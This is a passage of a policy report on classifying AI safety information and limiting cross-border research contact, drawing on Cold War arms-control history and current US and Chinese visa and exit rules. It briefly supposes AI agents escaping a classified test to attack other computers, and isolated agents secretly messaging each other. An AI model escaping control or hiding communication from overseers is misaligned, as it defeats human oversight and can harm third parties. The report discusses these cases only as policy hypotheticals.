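Journalists have so far been the most effective check on the framework. They revealed its exemption for open models, its vague definitions and the order that stopped the testing centre's reports. Their sources risked losing their jobs or their access to officials, but faced much less risk of prison because the framework was unclassified. If the government classified it, the same conversations could lead to prosecution under the Espionage Act. Reporters would still have strong protection against court orders blocking publication, but they would probably have less information to report.

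Officials sometimes classify information to prevent such reporting. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor, the Atomic Energy Commission, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body handles it. Almost none of the patients had given informed consent. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Commission wrote that it should release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and that it should classify such documents secret.

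Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, spent about six years investigating the injections and identified several of the patients in 1993. President Clinton then appointed an advisory committee, which got access to the secret files. Its 1995 report included Haywood's memo and concluded that officials had kept information about human experiments secret partly to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

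Executive Order 13526 now forbids officials from classifying information for such reasons. But Haywood put his reasons in writing, and his memo was secret until 1994. A more careful official would have cited national security, and only someone with access to the file could have objected. There is no public evidence that the government is hiding anything comparable about AI. The victims of an AI failure may also notice it themselves, as Hugging Face did, whereas the patients could not have known what they were being injected with. But if government testers found a dangerous ability in a model before it caused an accident, it would be easier to hide, because nobody outside would have seen a sign of it.

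### Would classification override the disclosure laws?

Some AI companies must now disclose safety information regardless of what the White House publishes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their methods for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new model when they release it. They must tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois also has disclosure rules. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess their risks, report serious incidents and give documents to regulators on request.

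Federal law prevails over state law when the two conflict, so no state could force a company to publish properly classified information. California's law largely avoids the conflict by letting a developer black out passages to protect national security or comply with federal law. The developer must keep the full text for five years and explain the omission as far as it can, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

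The limits of classification are less obvious. If Anthropic tests its own model, the results belong to Anthropic, so the government normally can't classify them, and California can require a summary. If the NSA tests the same model and gives Anthropic a classified assessment, the company must keep that assessment secret. No court has decided whether the company must also keep its own result secret if its engineers read the assessment, repeat the most worrying test on their own computers and get the same result. Officials might argue that the result is derived from classified information, while the company might argue that it is a fact about its own product.

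An unclassified nondisclosure agreement gives a company weaker grounds for withholding information. The June order lets the framework include one, but a company's voluntary promise does not ordinarily cancel its duties under state law. The company would probably rely instead on California's exception for national security. It is also untested whether the state's attorney general could challenge the company's judgement that the exception applies, and how a judge could assess that judgement without seeing what the company had withheld.

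Incident reports could bring state and federal requirements into conflict sooner. If a company's AI agents broke out of a classified government test and attacked someone else's computers, the company might owe California a report within 15 days while federal officials told it to say nothing. A sensible compromise would be to report the attack and its effects but not the test. Federal officials would then have to decide within those 15 days what was safe to disclose, and they often take much longer.

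European law has no general exception for information classified by the United States. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it still covers a commercial model that the NSA has examined. The European Commission can demand information about the model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that held a relevant but classified NSA assessment could face a fine in Europe for withholding it and prosecution in the United States for handing it over. The company could avoid both by not selling the model in Europe, or the United States and the EU could agree on what European regulators may see. Much of what the regulators receive would stay confidential, so the public might learn nothing more even if the United States shared everything with them.

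## Did Cold War limits on scientific contact harm arms control?

European regulators might eventually negotiate access to American assessments because most of their governments are US allies, but American and Soviet scientists in the Cold War worked for governments that aimed nuclear weapons at each other's cities. Any treaty limiting those weapons still raised technical questions that neither country could settle alone, such as whether instruments could distinguish a secret nuclear test from an earthquake. Keeping scientists apart for security reasons made these questions harder to answer. It is less clear that these restrictions ever prevented or delayed a treaty, because governments tended to relax them when they already wanted better relations.

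### Visas, passports and boycotts

Laws passed in 1950 and 1952 required US officials to keep out foreigners with links to Communist organizations, and the State Department refused passports to Americans it suspected of such links. Mark Oliphant, whose visit in 1941 had spurred the American bomb programme, applied for a visa in 1951 to attend a physics conference in Chicago and never received one. In 1952 the State Department refused the chemist Linus Pauling a passport to attend a meeting in London, where he planned to talk about proteins, though it relented that summer after protests. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not authorized the department to refuse passports because of people's beliefs or associations.

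Soviet controls were stricter and lasted much longer. Soviet citizens needed official permission to leave the country, and scientists who knew secrets were among the least likely to get it. In 1975 the government refused to let the physicist Andrei Sakharov collect his Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo. Sakharov had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb before he became a dissident, and officials said he still knew state secrets. The scientists who understood weapons best were therefore the hardest for foreigners to meet and discuss them with.

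Scientists also limited contact themselves. When the Soviet government exiled Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky in January 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy, and thousands of Western scientists pledged to boycott exchanges. The US government was already cutting official programmes because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and trying to restrict unclassified papers at conferences. But the National Academy made an exception for arms control, setting up a committee in 1980 that began meeting Soviet counterparts in 1981. The boycott therefore probably harmed ordinary science more than it harmed treaties.

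### Pugwash and the exchange agreement

Restrictions had begun to ease in the late 1950s. In July 1957 a small group of scientists from both sides met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. The meetings became a regular series, the Pugwash Conferences, and participants were supposed to attend as individuals rather than as government representatives.

*H-Diplo Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) describes how governments interfered a good deal with the Pugwash conferences. Communist authorities controlled who could take part from Czechoslovakia and China. Some American critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while some Soviet hawks thought it served Western imperialism. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade advisers to the US arms control agency to contact Soviet scientists separately through Pugwash. At other times American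 participants kept in close touch with the White House because this made their foreign counterparts take them more seriously. Scientists with no influence at home could speak freely at Pugwash but had less to offer the other side.

The two governments signed their first general exchange agreement in January 1958. It covered students and artists as well as scientists, and each side kept close track of how many people were exchanged. The first Soviet students at Columbia University included Oleg Kalugin, a KGB officer, and Alexander Yakovlev, later one of the main architects of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Kalugin's presence shows that American fears about spies were reasonable. Nobody can show that a year in New York made Yakovlev a reformer, and he harshly criticized the United States for decades afterwards.

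### Seven weeks in Geneva

Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to monitor a test ban before diplomats negotiated one. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first objected that experts couldn't settle a political question, but he gave way. Scientists from eight countries met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958.

The experts found explosions in the air and the oceans fairly easy to detect. Underground explosions were much harder, and they had data from only one, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), they accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. The method therefore needs clear signals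 from several stations for each event.

The Americans calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events as large as a one-kiloton explosion would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation had proposed 100 to 110. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships. His system would identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more, leaving 20 to 100 events a year that might require a visit by inspectors. Both sides agreed to recommend a system based on this plan.

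Herbert Scoville, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, soon afterwards wrote an account for government readers, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. In his account, the Soviet delegates were clearly waiting for orders. They asked for a day's delay before agreeing to keep the agenda technical. For several weeks they did not decide whether aircraft could be used to collect radioactive debris, apparently because Moscow feared spy flights.

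But the Soviet delegation also responded to evidence. When it presented theoretical estimates of how far away instruments could detect the sound of an explosion, three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 measurements from real tests and showed that the practical ranges were much shorter. The delegation accepted the Western text with minor changes. It later accepted foreign observers on some sampling flights over Soviet territory, and 15 to 20 monitoring posts in the Soviet Union, each with at least 30 people. It also agreed in principle to inspections, but wanted each member of the control commission to be able to veto them.

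Many of the American delegates had arrived believing that the Soviet Union wanted a treaty it could cheat on. Scoville wrote that every Western representative he discussed this with had changed his mind by the end. He reasoned, sensibly, that the Soviet scientists had pressed for a system that could detect one-kiloton explosions, whereas someone planning to cheat would have welcomed the Western suggestion of a less sensitive one. The delegates had learned something about Soviet leaders' intentions by arguing with Soviet scientists for seven weeks, although it did not prove what those leaders would do later.

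On August 22, the day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' report. He also offered to stop American tests for a year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing.

### The same data and two answers

The agreement among the scientists did not last. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, and the new data suggested that small explosions were harder to identify than the experts had thought. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data, but in November 1959 they sent scientists back to Geneva. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* uses verbatim records of the meetings to show how completely the two delegations disagreed.

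They couldn't even agree on how strong a signal an explosion of a given size produces. If *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *M* the seismic magnitude, they fitted these equations to the data:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two equations give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, but for a one-kiloton explosion the American equation gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so this difference greatly changed how many earthquakes a monitoring system would have to rule out. The Americans estimated 25,000 earthquakes a year above the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviet delegation's final figure was 3,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

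The Soviet scientists got their equation by leaving out smaller explosions and recalculating some magnitudes. They also wanted to exclude readings from two Californian stations that gave unusually low figures. The American mathematician John Tukey answered that other statisticians would look at anyone using such methods "in a very peculiar way".

American scientists also presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. A bomb 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima might then escape detection. The theory's two defenders were Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who strongly supported arms control. Their agreement suggests that the American position was not purely political. But Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. He found no evidence in the official records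 that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told the Americans to stress disagreement.

In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the nuclear powers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because many people thought seismologists could not monitor them well enough. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though governments had not built the Geneva network. They think the network would have made monitoring about ten times better than the American requirement.

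More meetings in 1959 would probably not have corrected this mistake. The scientists were already talking to each other, but they had too few underground explosions to study. Most seismic records were still on paper, and institutions rarely shared them. Openness about data could have helped more than more meetings. After the Rainier test, for example, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no instrument more than 400 kilometres (250 miles) away had detected it. Scientists who knew better protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres. But the Alaskan record behind the new figure contained many other signals of similar size, so it didn't show that a monitor could have picked out the explosion.

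Better seismology might still not have led to a complete test ban. By 1963 the two governments were arguing over whether to allow seven inspections a year or only two or three, and the Senate might have rejected a treaty with either number.

### How Soviet leaders came to limit missile defence

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against incoming missiles. Many American experts thought such defences would make the arms race worse. A country that feared its missiles might not get through could build more of them. A country with a partial defence might also be tempted to strike first, because it would then have to stop only the few missiles its enemy had left.

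In early 1964 Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash meeting in India. Evangelista and colleagues write that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the idea that both countries were safer if each could destroy the other, and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on defences when he met President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in 1967. His government signed a treaty limiting defences five years later.

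Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, makes the best-known case that contacts like these changed Soviet policy. His *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows networks of scientists, doctors and peace activists from Khrushchev's time to the early 1990s. He had access to Soviet archives, including those of the Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's Central Committee. He found a September 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, particularly valuable. Millionshchikov wrote it four months after the treaty was signed and was trying to persuade the government to keep supporting the group, so he had an obvious reason to exaggerate the group's influence.

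Kaufman (2011), in *Organizational Politics and Change in Soviet Military Policy*, argues instead that a model based on the organizational politics of the Soviet military best explains why the Soviet Union agreed to the treaty. The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to agree, because the defences around Moscow were weak and Congress had approved an American system in 1969. A Soviet leader could have wanted to stop a competition that the United States would probably win without believing anything American scientists said about stability.

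The Soviet government's actions after 1972 suggest that it accepted the argument for limiting defences only in part. It kept improving the defences around Moscow, as the treaty allowed, and built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that it later admitted had broken the treaty. American scientists probably gave Soviet colleagues an argument they could use at home, but the evidence doesn't show that it decided the outcome.

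Evangelista's case is stronger for the 1980s. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) argues that an international community of disarmament supporters considerably influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence. They could do so because power in the Soviet system was so concentrated that the few outsiders who reached the leadership could help change policy quickly. After 1989, activists could promote their ideas more freely but became less effective at getting the government to adopt them.

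### American instruments in Kazakhstan

The clearest example from the 1980s began on May 22, 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed putting seismic stations near the main American and Soviet nuclear test sites. The Soviet Academy of Sciences got its government's approval within six days. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks, and its first station was working on July 9. By the end of August, American and Soviet scientists were jointly running three stations about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk. Thomas Cochran, who negotiated the agreement for the NRDC, describes the project in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987).

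NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) described the project's purpose as showing that verification was not an obstacle to a test ban. The organizers had therefore chosen their conclusion before collecting any data, though the data could still count against it. The data were also relevant to the Reagan administration's disputed claim that the Soviet Union had probably broken a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons.

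Some of this suspicion came from a geological difference. The rock deep below Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock below the Kazakh site, so a Soviet explosion looks larger from far away than an American one of equal size. Analysts who ignored the difference, or corrected too little for it, overestimated Soviet tests. A station in Kazakhstan could measure the effect by recording American tests whose yields the US government knew. A wave travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan loses as much strength as one going the other way, so analysts could use these measurements to correct their estimates of Soviet tests. According to Cochran, the early results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

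The Soviet government also restricted the project. In July 1986 it had not decided whether the Americans could record Soviet tests (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Cochran expected it to leave the instruments running. But when Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military officer flew to each station a few days before every test to switch off and seal the equipment. Delays in restarting it kept the stations out of action about half the time. The Soviet Union had never announced its tests before, but the shutdowns gave a private American group advance notice of them.

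The US government made it harder for Soviet scientists to come to Nevada. Officials told five Soviet seismologists that they could visit the proposed station sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method for measuring yields. The administration wanted the Soviet Union to accept this method before the 1974 treaty was ratified. Soviet officials refused because they thought they would be renegotiating a treaty they had already signed. The seismologists could stay for only seven days, so they helped choose the sites in California from slides, maps and rock samples. Cochran complained that his American colleagues had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States.

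This is direct evidence that travel limits can obstruct verification work. The US visa conditions delayed the Nevada stations and protected no obvious secret, since the sites were outside the test area. The Soviet shutdowns protected information about Soviet weapons and let the rest of the project continue, but they lost the project a lot of data.

In 1988 the two governments let each other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at both test sites, using CORRTEX as well as seismology. They ratified the 1974 treaty two years later. The NRDC project may have made these visits easier to accept, because foreign scientists had already lived and worked near Semipalatinsk without causing a disaster. But in their Russian history, *Советско-американский проект*, Amramina and Pilipenko go rather too far in concluding that non-governmental organizations can achieve what politicians cannot. The project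 needed permission from both governments, and both limited what the scientists did.

### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

Treaties were not the only reason for rivals to talk. Each country also had an interest in the other's weapons being safe from accidents, thieves and rogue officers. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when the United States shared its methods in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He compared four cases:

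| Country | Period | Technology | Contact between weapons scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Simple | Little | Shared |
| China | 1990s | Complex | Recent and limited | Withheld |
| Pakistan | From the late 1990s | Complex | Almost none | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular | Shared |

In the early 1960s, American engineers were developing coded locks to stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to have similar locks. The basic idea was easy to convey, and in December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described it in a public speech. Soviet engineers could then design their own locks without seeing an American one.

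Later safety systems were much harder to share. Engineers built them deep inside the weapon, so that trying to bypass the lock would disable the bomb. Advising another country on such a system might mean discussing how that country's weapons worked or revealing how American ones did. It also involved tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working together and struggle to write down. For example, an engineer may know from experience which component tends to fail in a fire but not think to mention it until she sees a colleague's design.

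Ding argues that sharing this kind of knowledge depends on trust between the scientists, built through repeated contact. American engineers have to know how much they can say without revealing a design. The other side has to believe that the advice is honest and that the equipment contains no hidden switch or listening device. Officials at home are more likely to approve an exchange when they know that earlier ones stayed within the rules.

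American and Russian weapons scientists had begun to build such trust during the joint measurements of 1988. Their laboratory directors exchanged visits in early 1992, and in December 1994 the governments signed an agreement on warhead safety and security. The scientists could then work together on problems such as protecting weapons in storage and transit. This cooperation lasted until 2007, well after political relations had begun to deteriorate.

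The United States had no comparable relationship with Pakistan. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that after September 11, 2001, Washington spent nearly $100 million helping to secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The aid included helicopters and night-vision goggles, but not the advanced locks. Some American officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about US weapons from the locks, and Pakistani officials feared that the locks might contain a secret off switch.

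Four cases can't show that trust made the difference. Russia already had advanced weapons, so American advice was unlikely to improve its arsenal much, whereas Pakistan might have gained a good deal. Russia was also politically close to the United States in 1994 and had thousands of warheads that urgently needed better protection. But Ding's distinction between simple and complex technology explains why the United States shared the idea of a lock with the Soviet Union during some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, which these political differences do not.

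### China and the Cox Report

The exchanges with China ended just as they were becoming useful. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, gives the background in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). After the two countries began restoring relations in the early 1970s, China was eager to learn about nuclear science, power and safety, and the United States was eager to resume work that the 1949 revolution had interrupted. American and Chinese weapons laboratories began a formal exchange programme in 1994, and in 1998, at an institute near Beijing, they demonstrated methods for guarding and accounting for nuclear material.

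In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing classified information on seven American warheads. The report also described scientific visits as an opportunity for Chinese intelligence. The laboratory exchanges stopped, and comparable work resumed only in the mid-2000s.

Some of the suspicion had a real basis. In 1997 Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty to giving Chinese scientists classified information during a 1985 visit to China. American intelligence agencies concluded in April 1999 that espionage had probably accelerated China's weapons programme. But they listed open publications, conferences and China's own research as sources of its progress too, and said they could not determine how much each had contributed. Scholars at Stanford University, including Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had been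 in the American delegation at Geneva in 1959, criticized the Cox Report for factual errors and unsupported conclusions.

The government could have tightened security at its laboratories and still kept a programme on guarding nuclear material, since China had no obvious way to use better locks and inventories to improve a warhead. The visits could still have let Chinese scientists ask about other things, as Lee's case showed. Nobody has shown that a theft or accident occurred in China because the exchanges stopped, so the harm was a lost opportunity to reduce a risk of unknown size. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition had derailed official engagement by July 2026, when the non-profit NTI (2026) helped to host an unofficial meeting there.

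### Did contact cause the agreements?

In two of the three arms control cases, leaders acted first. The National Security Archive notes that the Soviet Union halted its tests in March 1958 and that the leaders then agreed to hold the experts' conference. Gorbachev suspended Soviet tests in July 1985, ten months before the NRDC's proposal, and had already said that verification would be no obstacle to a ban. Soviet economic weakness also gave him a reason to reduce military competition, regardless of what scientists told him. The ABM case fits Evangelista's argument better, because American scientists were arguing for limits years before Soviet leaders accepted them, though Kaufman's explanation fits the same dates.

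Many observers therefore think the scientists had little influence, and some give President Reagan all the credit for ending the Cold War. In *The End of the Cold War*, a review of Evangelista's book, Abrams (2001) dismisses part of that view as "conservative mythology". He was hardly neutral, since he had helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, one of the movements in the book. The seismic project's history complicates both views. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times that the project's ultimate objective was to have no tests, but the Soviet Union resumed testing within a year because the United States had never stopped.

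State control of the Soviet delegates weakens the idea that scientists persuaded one another as independent experts, but it also made some of their concessions more valuable. When the Soviet delegation at Geneva delayed for several weeks and then accepted foreign observers on aircraft, the Americans could assume that Moscow had approved. According to a July 1986 newspaper report, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov said the authorities had agreed to let their scientists cooperate with the Americans independently. That permission was a sign of what the government was prepared to accept.

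Scientific contact exposed both sides to espionage. Scoville, an intelligence officer, noticed that the Soviet delegates strongly favoured putting every kind of detector at each monitoring post, and inferred that the Soviet Union very likely did the same at home. Soviet officials had some reason to fear that inspections would help American spies. Any government that allows scientific contact has to expect that it will reveal something it did not mean to share.

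Even so, contact gave governments information they would have had trouble getting otherwise. At Geneva it changed what Western officials believed about Soviet intentions, and in Kazakhstan it produced measurements that helped test an accusation of cheating. Neither result required leaders to trust each other, and neither was enough to produce a complete test ban. The evidence best supports the view that contact rarely made leaders want an agreement but could help them work out one they could verify. Limits on contact did the most harm when they stopped people who were already working on a specific problem, as in Nevada in 1986 and China in 1999.

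Ding's distinction probably applies to AI as well. A developer can explain in a paragraph that supposedly isolated agents may find ways to send each other messages, and a rival in another country can then check its own systems. Showing the rival how to detect deception inside a particular model might take months of work with that model's weights and the developer's private tools. American and Russian weapons scientists worked for a few government laboratories, so a small number of officials could approve their meetings and learn whom to trust. Most frontier AI researchers, by contrast, work for companies that compete even within the same country, and a company might refuse for commercial reasons to share a safety method abroad, even after its government had agreed.

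## What happens when AI researchers cannot work across borders?

Governments can keep AI researchers apart without classifying anything, by controlling who may enter a country, leave it, take a job or receive a grant. By late 2026 the United States and China were both doing this, although neither had banned its researchers from working with the other's. Several of the American rules are general immigration rules, and the public knows about the strictest Chinese ones only through unnamed sources.

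### Getting into the United States

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued on May 29, 2020, is the American rule aimed most directly at technology transfer. According to the University of Massachusetts (2020), it denies student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers who have links to organizations supporting "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. Having studied at, worked for or taken money from such an organization counts as a link. The White House said at the time that China was using graduate students to steal American technology.

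The rule may now affect more AI researchers. On June 10, 2026, the Defense Department updated its list of "Chinese military companies", which includes Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers. An immigration law firm warns in Law and Border's *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* (2026) that ties to a listed company may lead to a visa refusal. If so, a student who interned at Alibaba could lose a place on an American doctoral programme.

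US officials have sometimes announced broader restrictions than the government adopted. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields", according to TRT World's *Rubio says US will begin revoking visas for Chinese students*. About 277,000 Chinese students were in the country in the 2023–24 academic year. Three months after Rubio's announcement, Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

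Other rules apply to many nationalities, and courts have suspended some of them:

- In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, through a proclamation published as the Federal Register's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025). He has extended it to September 2027, but a court ruling bars the government from collecting the money during its appeal, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026).
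- The H-1B lottery now favours higher-paid applicants. This probably helps frontier companies, which pay researchers very well, at the expense of small safety groups that have to enter the same lottery.
- In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security limited student and exchange stays to four years, as The Standard's *US to tighten visa regulations for foreign students, journalists* (2026) reported. American doctorates often take longer, so many students would have needed extensions. A judge paused the rule on September 14, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause* (2026).
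- Since January 1, 2026 an expanded travel ban has suspended entry for people from a list of countries if they were abroad without a valid visa on that date, as UC Merced's *12/16/2025 Presidential Proclamation* (2025) explains. The list includes Iran but not China.

### Grants, jobs and a conference

A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, also directed federal agencies to make applicants for research awards disclose foreign jobs and funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 then barred people in "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from receiving these awards. Roughly, these are programs that are linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or that reward a researcher for transferring technology or hiding the arrangement. The Act generally exempts ordinary publishing and conference talks, so a grantee may still write a paper with a colleague in Beijing.

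Companies have to follow the deemed-export rules described earlier, which don't apply to permanent residents. A company that hired only citizens would probably break the law. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to reject refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a complaint that its export-control checks discriminated in this way. Companies can still vet people individually, and the Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening because of concerns about Chinese espionage. An AI company would therefore need a government requirement before it could hire only citizens, and a classified contract could provide one for the staff who work on it.

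Sanctions law also affects conferences. NeurIPS, one of the world's largest AI conferences, cannot review or publish work from people and organizations on the main US sanctions list, or from anyone it reasonably believes is affiliated with them, under its *Institutional Eligibility* policy. On March 23, 2026, the conference released a handbook that linked to a tool covering many more organizations, according to The Transmitter (2026). The handbook appeared to exclude Huawei, a past sponsor.

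Two days later the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers and providing services to the conference, according to Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology* (2026). China's largest science association then stopped funding travel to NeurIPS and said it would no longer count papers accepted there as qualifying research, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). On March 27 the organizers apologized, blamed a miscommunication with their lawyers, and restored the narrower policy (NeurIPS, 2026). The wider ban that set off the boycott was the result of a mistaken link, and no law had required it.

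### Getting out of China

China's published rule on exit bans took effect on September 15, 2026. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has violated export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The law firm CMS interprets the provision the same way in *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026). The regulation limits most other exit bans to between six months and three years, but it sets no time limit for this one.

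Officials must normally give the person written reasons for a ban and explain how to appeal. They need not if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might first learn of a ban at the airport. The official announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mentioned only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures".

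Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, thinks only actual cases will show outsiders how broadly China applies its new powers, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). A commentary by the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported use of the technology provision by November 6.

In May 2026, unnamed sources told Bloomberg about a separate set of limits, under which certain founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials reportedly choose people by their importance to the country as well as by their rank or employer. By September, the sources said that some AI and chip executives' spouses and children also needed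 approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The industry ministry did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

If the reports are accurate, China is restricting the people foreign safety researchers would most want to meet, because those people know how the country's best models behave during training. The policy could also backfire if ambitious engineers move abroad before they become important enough to need permission.

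### How much of an American laboratory is foreign?

MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, examined researchers with papers at NeurIPS in 2022 and used the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for birthplace. Among roughly the top fifth of researchers, it found:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| First degree | 18% | 47% |
| Workplace in 2022 | 42% | 28% |
| Workplace in 2019 | 59% | 11% |
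| First degree of those working in the United States | 37% | 38% |

These figures are four years old. The share of researchers working in China had more than doubled in three years, so it may well be higher now. DeepSeek also shows that a leading Chinese team doesn't have to train in America. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. They found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

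The last row of the table permits a rough estimate of what a citizens-only rule would do. About 63 per cent of the top researchers in the United States took their first degree abroad. Let *n* be the share of them who have since become US citizens, and *f* the share of the American-educated researchers who are not citizens. The rule would then exclude

0.63 × (1 − *n*) + 0.37 × *f*

of the researchers. There are no good public figures for *n* or *f* in AI, so the values below are guesses.

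| Assumption | *n* | *f* | Share excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many have become citizens | 50% | 5% | 33% |
| Middle case | 25% | 10% | 51% |
| Few have become citizens | 10% | 15% | 62% |

A rule against Chinese nationals alone would exclude 19 to 34 per cent, using the same range for *n* and counting only people with a first degree from China. The sample includes universities, where many researchers are doctoral students on visas, so a company with older staff might lose fewer. A laboratory that also required security clearances would lose more, because investigators can turn down citizens with close relatives abroad. Even so, the lowest estimate is a third of the research staff, and the remaining staff could not replace them quickly. The government could reduce the loss by applying the rule only to the few teams that handle model weights.

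Direct collaboration between the United States and China is much less common than cross-border employment. Stanford University's AI Index found that joint US-Chinese papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 per cent in the final year. WIRED found that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in 2025 (2.7 per cent) had authors at institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 per cent) the year before. Political tension has not ended this collaboration, but there is so little of it that an American rule on hiring would probably do more harm to research than a ban on joint papers.

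### Would nationality rules have stopped the known thefts?

The security case for restricting cross-border AI research starts from real thefts. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as an engineer in 2019, later spent about a year copying files on its AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers. During that time, he took a senior role at one Chinese start-up and founded another. According to prosecutors, he had a colleague scan his badge so that he appeared to be at work in California while he was in China. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

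He had also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. China has run many such programmes to bring scientists and technology home, and most of what they pay for, such as a professorship or a laboratory, is legal. But a US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that some contracts required researchers to hand over intellectual property or keep the agreement secret. An engineer with access to valuable files can therefore expect a reward for taking them, even if no spy contacts him.

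A citizens-only rule would have kept Ding out of Google and the Saudi engineer accused of bugging OpenAI out of that company. A rule against Chinese nationals would have missed the engineer. The deemed-export rules would not have stopped Ding if he was a permanent resident.

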